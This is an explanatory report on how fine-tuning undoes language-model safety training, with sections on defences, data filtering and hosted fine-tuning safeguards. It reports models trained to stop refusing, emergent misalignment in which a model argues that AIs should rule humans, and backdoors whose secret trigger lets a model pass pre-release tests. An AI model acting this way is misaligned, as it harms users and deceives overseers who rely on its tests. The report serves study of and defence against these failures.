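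Fine-tuning raised the model's scores substantially on many biology tests, partly because the model stopped refusing. On one set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the fine-tuned version passed the approximate expert baseline of 20%. Much of that gain probably came from ability the model already had but did not show when it refused. The model remained below the experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, where refusals had not been the obstacle, even after training aimed at that skill.

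The released model never refused the cybersecurity test tasks, so fine-tuning had no refusals to remove. Further training raised its score on professional-level challenges only slightly, within the margin of error. In simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach too soon.

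The fine-tuned models scored below OpenAI's o3 on nearly all of the company's own tests and about the same on a set of outside biology tests. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached "High" capability in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). For biology, "High" means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

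This is unusually direct evidence, since OpenAI used its best methods against its own model. But OpenAI was also deciding whether to release that model, and Wallace and colleagues list reasons why a real attacker might get further, including the study's small training sets and simple tools. They did not give rival open-weight models the same training, so their comparison understates what those models could do after malicious fine-tuning.

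The study is also a poor guide to the open-weight models of late 2026. In July, AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, on a simulated attack on a corporate network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the unmodified model completed it in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The network had no active defenders, and OpenAI had used different simulations, so the results are not directly comparable with those for gpt-oss. Even so, a malicious user now starts with a more capable model. They would not have needed to remove refusals from Kimi K3, because its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

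Fine-tuning can also restore abilities that a developer left out on purpose. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the pretraining data of models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. This made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins, but further training on relevant data restored the lost performance, for only about $80 of chip time even in the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters. The cost rose with model size, and the result may not carry over to chat models, which are far larger and learn from much broader data. AISI still considers filtering one of the more promising safeguards, because undoing it often takes much more computing than undoing post-training.

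### Ordinary fine-tuning also weakens refusals

A company that fine-tunes a model for its own work usually wants it to keep refusing harmful requests. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, tested whether models do so when the new training data contains nothing harmful. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 256 or about 10,000 examples, using the released version of each model and two versions with extra safety training. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model answered unsafely.

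| Model | Before | 100 harmless examples, full training | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, as released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Llama, 256 safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 58.8% |
| Llama, 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |
| Qwen, as released | 7.3% | 63.6% | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Qwen, 256 safety examples | 0% | 72.4% | 0.1% | 21.2% |
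| Qwen, 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 67.5% | 2.5% | 16.7% |

The Llama model with 256 extra safety examples gave no unsafe answers before fine-tuning and the most afterward, so its perfect initial score did not show that its safety would last.

The full-training column probably overstates the risk to a careful company. The same training lowered the released Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0%, a loss that most customers would notice and correct. With LoRA, the MMLU score barely changed and the released model's refusals held up through the first 100 examples. With 5,000 examples, the refusals weakened, but MMLU fell by only about three points. A company that checked only its model's general ability could easily miss the weaker refusals.

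### When narrow training spreads

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour unrelated to the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The model then sometimes gave harmful advice on unrelated questions or argued that AIs should rule over humans. This broader misbehaviour did not appear when the training requests said the flawed code was for a security class. The model seems to have learned what kind of assistant it was supposed to be, as well as to write insecure code.

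Later work has confirmed the effect but suggests it is less uniform. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tests eight open-weight models on thirteen training datasets and measures eight kinds of misbehaviour separately. It counts misbehaviour only when both the question and the content of the misbehaviour fall outside the training subject, and it uses models trained on matched harmless data as a control. Two models with the same overall rate of misalignment can misbehave in quite different ways. For example, one might mislead users while the other encourages them to take dangerous risks.

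Some of the unevenness seems to come from the starting model. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activations on a test question, recorded before the narrow training, could help predict how badly it would answer afterwards. The training also shifted activations in similar directions for the training prompts and unrelated test prompts, which may be how the misbehaviour spreads. Changing the training schedule did not produce a model that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed clearly better aligned elsewhere.

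How easily training can reverse emergent misalignment is less certain. Earlier work suggested that a little good training quickly repairs a misaligned model. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) put models through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment, and most of this rapid recovery disappeared when they controlled for answer length. They reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the data. Sudden changes inside the model, which earlier work had linked to the onset of misalignment, did not consistently coincide with changes in behaviour.

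### Why so little training is enough

A common explanation is that alignment is concentrated in an answer's first few tokens. An answer that opens with "I'm sorry" almost always goes on to refuse, and one that opens with "Sure" usually goes on to help. As a hypothetical example, suppose an aligned model opens its answers to harmful requests with a refusal 99% of the time, then complies in 2% of those answers and in 95% of the others. It complies with about 3% of harmful requests overall. If training lowers the chance of a refusing opening to 20% and changes nothing else, the model complies 76% of the time. Ordinary training examples nearly always begin by helping, so they may teach the model to open its answers to harmful requests the same way, even if the examples contain nothing harmful.

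Guo and colleagues' experiments partly support this. When they made the damaged Llama models begin with a refusal phrase, unsafe answers fell from 59.6% to 2.1% for the model with 10,000 safety examples, and from 85.7% to 34.9% for the model with 256. The second model often complied anyway, so its opening words were only part of the problem. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) gives another reason for doubt, reporting that harmless fine-tuning also quickly undid a form of alignment designed to keep a model refusing deeper into an answer.

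Another explanation is that refusals depend on a small part of the network, so small changes to the weights can disrupt them. Guo and colleagues measured how sharply the probability of a refusal responds to small weight changes in different directions. Among the 64 most sensitive directions in each part of the network, a single direction accounted for an average of 49% of the total sensitivity for refusals, compared with 27% for answers to science questions. After training on 100 harmless examples, sensitivity in part of the last layer rose 11.2-fold for refusals and only 1.2-fold for science answers. The Llama models still answered more than half of the harmful requests when the team chose the harmless examples that should have conflicted least with safety, which is evidence against the idea that a few examples cause most of the harm.

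Small weight changes can have large effects in other kinds of training too, as Morris and colleagues showed by training only 13 parameters. Refusals may differ from those cases because alignment mostly reweights answers that the model could already give, so further training does not have to teach it how to write a harmful one.

The model's ability to recognise a harmful request also seems to survive fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues used the network's last step to translate the activations of earlier layers into words. After harmless fine-tuning, the signal for refusing words still rose through the layers, but the signal for complying words rose earlier and higher. When a model had been trained on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples brought unsafe answers back to 0%, and after 5,000 harmless examples, 50 were enough. That is too few to teach a model what is harmful, so it must have kept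 most of that knowledge. However, the team checked for side effects mainly with multiple-choice tests, which might not show whether the model had also started refusing harmless requests.

The paper's main causal test is less convincing. The researchers copied the last layer's activations at the first token from the aligned model into the damaged one, which restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. But a model computes its next token almost directly from those activations, so copying them would restore most of the preference wherever the damage was.

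Researchers working on defences have proposed other causes, and several could be true at once. *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment* (2025) cites work that attributes the loss of alignment to drift in the model's internal representations and work that attributes it to the reactivation of harmful knowledge. Its own explanation is that fine-tuning makes a model forget some of its alignment examples sooner than others.

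### Whether the alignment method matters

There is very little evidence on whether SFT, DPO or online reinforcement learning produces the most durable alignment, and the theoretical arguments conflict. Reinforcement learning penalises the model's own mistakes, which might make good behaviour more robust. But Shenfeld and colleagues found that it keeps a model closer to its starting point than SFT does, so later training might have less to undo.

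Guo and colleagues studied models aligned with SFT and models aligned with DPO, and both kinds failed. They did not test PPO and warn that other methods may give different results. The gpt-oss models provide some evidence about reinforcement learning. Wallace and colleagues say the models' safety training included deliberative alignment, which combines SFT with reinforcement learning. Malicious fine-tuning still reduced refusals to nearly zero, so this combination does not protect a model from a capable attacker. The result does not show whether removing the refusals took more effort than it would have after SFT alone.

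Comparisons between released models are no clearer. Hossain and colleagues found signs that post-training affected resistance to tampering, but in opposite directions for Llama 3 and Qwen3. The two families differ in data, architecture and training, and Qwen's developers have not published the details of its alignment, so nobody can attribute the difference to an algorithm.

The methods change a model's internals in different ways. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, trained three small models with six methods and tested how easily a simple classifier could tell preferred answers from rejected ones using the models' activations. KTO and GRPO made this easier, PPO and SimPO left it about the same, and DPO and ORPO made it harder in two of the three models. A clearer internal distinction might survive further training better,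 but the team did not test this. They also started from instruction-tuned models and used general preference data, so the results are only weak evidence about refusals.

A fair test would align copies of one base model with each method, using the same preference data, and then give every copy the same further training. None of these studies did that. Guo and colleagues came closest to a controlled comparison, but they varied the amount of safety data instead of the algorithm. After full training on 100 harmless examples, the Llama model with 10,000 safety examples had a rate of unsafe answers 26 percentage points lower than the one with 256. For Qwen, the difference was only five points.

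## Whether alignment can be made to last

Ordinary alignment gives little protection against someone who can train the model further, because a little training can change which answers the model is most likely to give. Researchers have therefore designed defences for developers to apply before releasing the weights, since developers can do nothing more afterwards. An attacker who has the weights can choose the data, the learning rate and how long to train.

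An attacker wants a model that answers harmful requests and is still capable. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveyed fifteen defences and sorted them by which of these two aims they are meant to block. Anchoring defences are meant to make harmful training ineffective, so that the model keeps refusing. Self-destruction defences let the model learn to answer harmful requests, but are designed so that this training also ruins its general ability.

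### Four kinds of defence

All fifteen defences start from an ordinary alignment loss, L_align, which is low when the model refuses harmful requests and does well on harmless ones. They differ in what they add to this loss or how they change it, and Zloczower and colleagues reduce these differences to four templates.

One template makes alignment robust to bounded changes. With θ for the model's weights, δ for a small change and L_ability for the loss on ordinary tasks, the developer minimises:

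(largest L_align(θ + δ) for any allowed δ) + λ · L_ability(θ)

Vaccine, a 2024 defence, applies the changes to the model's activations instead of its weights. Suppose the alignment loss is 0.1 with no change, 0.5 after the worst allowed change, and 3.0 after a change twice as large. Training aims to reduce the 0.5 loss, not the 3.0 loss, so the defence may offer no protection against an attacker who makes changes larger than the allowed size.

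Another template tries to remove the information that a model would need to give harmful answers:

L_align(θ) − β · L_harm(θ) + α · R(θ)

L_harm is the model's prediction loss on harmful answers, and the minus sign means training makes those answers harder to predict. R measures how much useful structure remains in the activations for harmful text. RepNoise reduces R by pushing these activations towards random noise.

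A developer can also simulate the attack during alignment:

L_align(θ) + λ · R(θ′)

Here θ′ is the model's weights after a simulated attack, and R penalises whatever the developer doesn't want the model to do at those weights. Booster simulates a single step of harmful training and penalises the resulting drop in harmful loss. If the step lowers the loss from 3.0 to 2.6, the penalty is 0.4λ. CTRAP uses the same template to make the model self-destruct under attack, training it to answer ordinary conversation with a fixed error token at θ′.

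The last template links harmful ability to general ability without simulating an attack:

L_align(θ) + L_couple(θ)

Self-Degraded Defense (SDD) trains the model to respond to harmful requests with fluent, harmless answers on unrelated subjects. An attacker who trains the model to comply with those requests has to undo this behavior, which should damage the model's general ability to follow instructions.

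### Training for longer

Each template assumes a limited attacker, for example by setting a maximum distance or simulating only a short attack. Researchers also usually test a defence against a fixed amount of harmful training, but a real attacker can keep training. Zloczower and colleagues therefore ran the same attack for much longer and measured the model along the way.

The team applied six defences to four open-weight chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and attacked each combination at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. Each attack trained the model on 9,000 harmful examples for three passes. An automated judge, StrongREJECT, scored answers to other harmful requests from 0 to 1 for usefulness. The team measured general ability as average accuracy on 600 questions from four standard tests.

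Harmfulness ended above its level at release in all 72 runs, with a mean rise of 0.372 and a range of 0.022 to 0.520. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the defences made almost no difference after three passes. The six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model finished at 0.528.

The attacker had less success in some runs. The table shows four defended models at the highest learning rate. Vulnerability-Aware Alignment (VAA) protects against bounded changes and gives extra weight to the alignment examples the model currently handles worst.

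| Model and defence | Final harmfulness | Ability at release | Final ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, Vaccine | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| Zephyr, CTRAP | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| Qwen3, VAA | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| Zephyr, VAA | at most 0.069 | 0.425 | 0.378 |

The attack on Llama-2 succeeded completely, since the model became both more harmful and more capable. With CTRAP, the attacked Zephyr lost some of its ability, as the defence's designers intended, but far from all of it. With VAA, Qwen3's accuracy was about what guessing would give on four-option questions, although VAA is an anchoring defence and was not designed to have this effect.

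VAA on Zephyr is the one clear case of a defence that held, and it did so at every learning rate. But before any attack, the defence had already cut Zephyr's score on the ability tests by more than a third, from 0.664. A model that has lost so much ability may resist harmful training partly because it has become worse at learning or answering anything. The team also points out that the attack lasted only three passes, and a longer one might have succeeded.

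Zloczower and colleagues conclude that most defences delay harmful training rather than prevent it. The delay looks small, because in most runs harmfulness rose within the first pass, over the same range of training as in the undefended model. Individual results could change, since the study used one dataset, ran each combination once, and tested no defence that removes harmful information. RepNoise is such a defence, and the team cites earlier work by Qi and colleagues, who found that changing details such as the random seed or the fine-tuning data overturned the original conclusions about it. The five defended versions of Llama 3 in TamperBench also failed, so the general result doesn't depend on this one experiment.

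### Simulating a stronger attack

If the problem is that the simulated attacks are too short, longer ones might help, but they would take much more compute. A developer who simulated 300 steps of harmful training before each of 1,000 alignment updates would need 300,000 extra training steps.

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes PATCHER, which avoids most of this by reusing the result. It trains a copy of the model on harmful data for 300 steps and subtracts the original weights from the new ones. The difference, δ, is the change that the attack made. For the next 1,000 updates, the developer trains the model to refuse both with and without that change:

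α · L_safe(θ + δ) + (1 − α) · L_safe(θ)

L_safe is the loss on safe answers, and α was 0.5 in the main experiments. PATCHER then simulates a new attack on the updated model, and repeats the cycle 15 times. Simulated attacks of only 50 steps gave little protection. Attacks of 300 steps gave much more, and longer ones brought smaller gains.

The main tests used the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The attack trained all the model's weights on 200 harmful examples mixed with 800 school mathematics problems. The harmful examples came either from the dataset PATCHER had used for its simulations or from one of two others. The table gives the share of harmful test requests that the attacked model answered and how long alignment took. TAR is an earlier defence that runs a new simulation of several attack steps for each update.

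| Alignment method | Familiar data | Second dataset | Third dataset | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 56.0% | 70.4% | 76.1% | 1.00 |
| Vaccine | 72.6% | 78.5% | 84.5% | 1.33 |
| Booster | 57.4% | 68.2% | 77.7% | 3.32 |
| TAR | 91.2% | 92.1% | 97.0% | 2.50 |
| PATCHER | 18.2% | 37.1% | 71.4% | 2.25 |

PATCHER did much better than the others on familiar data, and its protection lasted through an attack of 2,000 steps, nearly seven times as long as those it had simulated. But it was hardly better than ordinary SFT on the third dataset, which matters because a real attacker chooses the data. The protection also weakened as the number of attack examples grew. Zloczower and colleagues tested six other defences against 9,000 harmful examples with no harmless ones mixed in, but PATCHER has yet to be tested this way. Vaccine and TAR did worse than no special defence at all, which is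 another sign that these results depend heavily on the set-up.

VaccineBooster, the method proposed in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, combines two existing defences by adding Vaccine's perturbation of the activations to Booster's simulated harmful step in each update. After an attack on Llama-2-7B with 500 harmful examples, the refusal rate with VaccineBooster fell from 100% to 20%. The rate after the attack was 30% with Vaccine alone and 50% with Booster alone. However, VaccineBooster's answers scored safest on OpenAI's moderation tool, at 0.315 compared with 0.411 for Vaccine and 0.401 for Booster (lower is safer).

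These figures come from ten test prompts, so 20% means two refusals. In a repeat run with identical settings, the model refused four. The main comparison also lacks a model with ordinary alignment, so it can't show how much any of the three defences helped. The results suggest that a model can refuse less often while giving less harmful answers, but the experiment is too small to show that combining the defences is worthwhile.

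VaccineBooster takes about four forward and backward passes per update where ordinary alignment takes one. PATCHER takes 2.25 times as long as ordinary SFT. Running its simulated attack in parallel reduces this to 1.55 times but raises total memory from 35 GB to 91 GB. These requirements are modest for a developer. Even four times the compute of InstructGPT's supervised fine-tuning would have been only about 0.5% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3. Developers can't yet protect their models this way because the defences don't work well enough, not because they need too much compute or memory.

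### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Post-training defences are meant to stop an attacker from bringing out abilities the model already has. The alternative is to keep the model from acquiring those abilities. If a model never learned how a particular virus spreads, an attacker who removes its refusals will not get the answer without first training it on the subject.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by pretraining several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens. A program searched every document for terms associated with dangerous biology, and about 8% of the pretraining documents contained at least two. The strictest filter removed all of these. A milder version used a small neural network to check the flagged documents in the last stage of training and restore the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for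 training.

The team measured dangerous knowledge with questions from WMDP-Bio, a test of weapons-related biology that is fairly harmless in itself. On questions without answer options, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, more than ten times as much as the best post-training defences withstood. Harmless fine-tuning quickly undid one of those defences, but it did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

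O'Brien and colleagues do not regard 300 million tokens as a large obstacle in itself. Each attack took about 17 hours on two chips, and anyone who can run 100 steps of training can probably run thousands. They think good data would be harder to obtain. The WMDP tests and datasets cost more than $200,000 to make, and material on real weapons would require rarer expertise. Maiwald and colleagues spent $80 restoring filtered abilities in protein models, which also suggests that computing is the smaller obstacle.

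Filtering can be combined with active suppression. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, interrupted pretraining on a filtered dataset with updates that deliberately made the model worse at predicting medical text, their stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. Stronger suppression also made the model worse at predicting the text it was meant to learn, but this trade-off improved as models grew. O'Brien's team instead combined filtering with training on false information about biological threats and found no convincing benefit over filtering alone.

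### What filtering cannot protect

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues put a relevant scientific abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions on it about as well as the unfiltered ones. This matters for agents that can search the web, though a person could usually find the same page without the model. Adding circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's activations on harmful subjects, prevented the models from using the abstracts, but it failed when the attacker also fine-tuned the model.

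Filtering also seems to work better for keeping harmful knowledge out of a model than for preventing harmful conduct. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which developers removed toxic or otherwise harmful text from the training data. After safety training, these models were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that precise facts come from a small share of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness or compliance doesn't depend on precise knowledge. If so, filtering can do little to protect most of the guidelines developers write. For example, it could not protect a rule against personal diagnoses, because a model needs medical knowledge to give the information the rule permits.

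The same difficulty arises when a dangerous skill overlaps with a useful one. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) reports that before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from both the model's training text and its reinforcement learning tasks, while trying to keep its general programming skills. Moonshot said it wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would extend the frontier of hacking ability.

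*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives results from the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained without the filtering meant to reduce hacking skills solved 90.5% of tasks, the released version 81%, and the earlier Kimi K3 33.3%. Filtering therefore removed about a sixth of the improvement over K3. The new model was built from K3, so it may have kept much of K3's existing ability. Finding a flaw in a program also takes many of the same skills as fixing one.

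AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that, on three new simulated networks, the filtered model still performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June. No earlier open-weight model had reached that level. Moonshot's filtering probably made the model somewhat less dangerous, but neither set of results shows how much fine-tuning it would take to restore the ability that filtering removed.

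Most leading laboratories already do some basic data filtering, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), and Maiwald and colleagues describe it as the usual safeguard for biological models. The developers of Evo 2, for instance, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers the method effective against some abilities but warns of high costs, filtering errors and damage to the quality of the data. Errors arise partly because unwanted passages often occur in otherwise useful documents, which is the reason for filtering individual tokens instead.

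Larger models may benefit more from filtering. Maiwald and colleagues cite experiments on models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, in which filtering reduced the unwanted ability most in the largest models. All of these models were far smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has about 3 trillion parameters.

### Safeguards in hosted fine-tuning

A company that fine-tunes models for its customers can screen their data and test the resulting model, and it can also change how the model learns from the data.

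Screening out harmful training examples is sufficient on its own only if it catches nearly all of them. In *SafeGrad*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on 1,000 examples, and the 50 harmful ones among them were enough to make the model answer 34.9% of harmful requests unsafely. If a customer uploaded 1,000 examples, 250 of them harmful, and screening removed 80% of the harmful ones, 50 would remain among 800, a slightly higher proportion than in that experiment.

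*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* adds that screening can miss harmful examples that a customer has disguised, and that privacy rules or contracts may prevent a full inspection. Screening also can't help when harmless data weakens refusals. None of these papers measures how much harmful data a real provider's screening catches. The main evidence is the finding by Davies and colleagues that the defences of fine-tuning services were ineffective overall.

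Mixing safety examples into the customer's data is simple and works well when little of that data is harmful. Yi and colleagues compared this approach, called SafeInstr, with several others, using 100 safety examples. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the model answered unsafely and its average accuracy on the customer's task, classifying film reviews.

| Method | 5% harmful data | 10% | 25% | Task accuracy |
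|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.9% | 51.0% | 53.8% | 94.3% |
| Safety examples mixed in (SafeInstr) | 3.1% | 16.7% | 37.5% | 94.2% |
| Safety prompt added after training (PTST) | 3.7% | 7.3% | 19.7% | 93.4% |
| SafeGrad | 3.3% | 3.9% | 4.2% | 93.7% |

SafeInstr fails at higher proportions because the harmful examples and the safety examples push the weights in opposite directions. SafeGrad, the team's own method, removes the part of the customer's update that opposes safety. Suppose a model had only two weights, the safety examples produced an update of (0, 1), and the customer's data produced (3, −2). The −2 works against safety, so SafeGrad changes the customer's update to (3, 0), then adds the safety update to get (3, 1). The model still learns from the customer's data because the 3 is kept. SafeGrad also trains the model to match the original model's full probabilities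 on the safety examples, which provide more information than a single correct refusal would.

Yi and colleagues found almost no conflict between the two updates when the data was entirely harmless. Removing conflicts would therefore do little to prevent the accidental damage that harmless data can cause, so the safety examples would have to prevent it.

Screening and mixing probably work better together than either alone. In the example above, screening would reduce the harmful share from 25% to about 6%. If the results carry over, a model trained with SafeInstr would then answer between 3.1% and 16.7% of harmful requests unsafely, compared with 37.5% without screening.

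A test before release can catch some of what gets through if it measures how often the model answers harmful requests. In Yi's experiments, ordinary fine-tuning gave about 94% accuracy on the customer's task whether the model answered a third of harmful requests or half of them. Testing the model on enough harmful requests easily reveals the difference. For a model that answers 35% of them, the standard error of the measured rate is about 15 percentage points with ten prompts and 1.5 with a thousand.

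There is little evidence on how well providers' own tests work, and the research on defences is hard to combine into a recommendation. In *SafeTuneBed*, Hossain and colleagues reviewed 24 recent fine-tuning defences and found that more than 60% had been tested on a combination of datasets that no other method used. They also describe attacks that teach a model to misbehave only when a prompt contains a secret trigger. Such a model could pass a thousand-question test and still give its owner harmful answers, so a provider would also need to monitor what the model writes in use.
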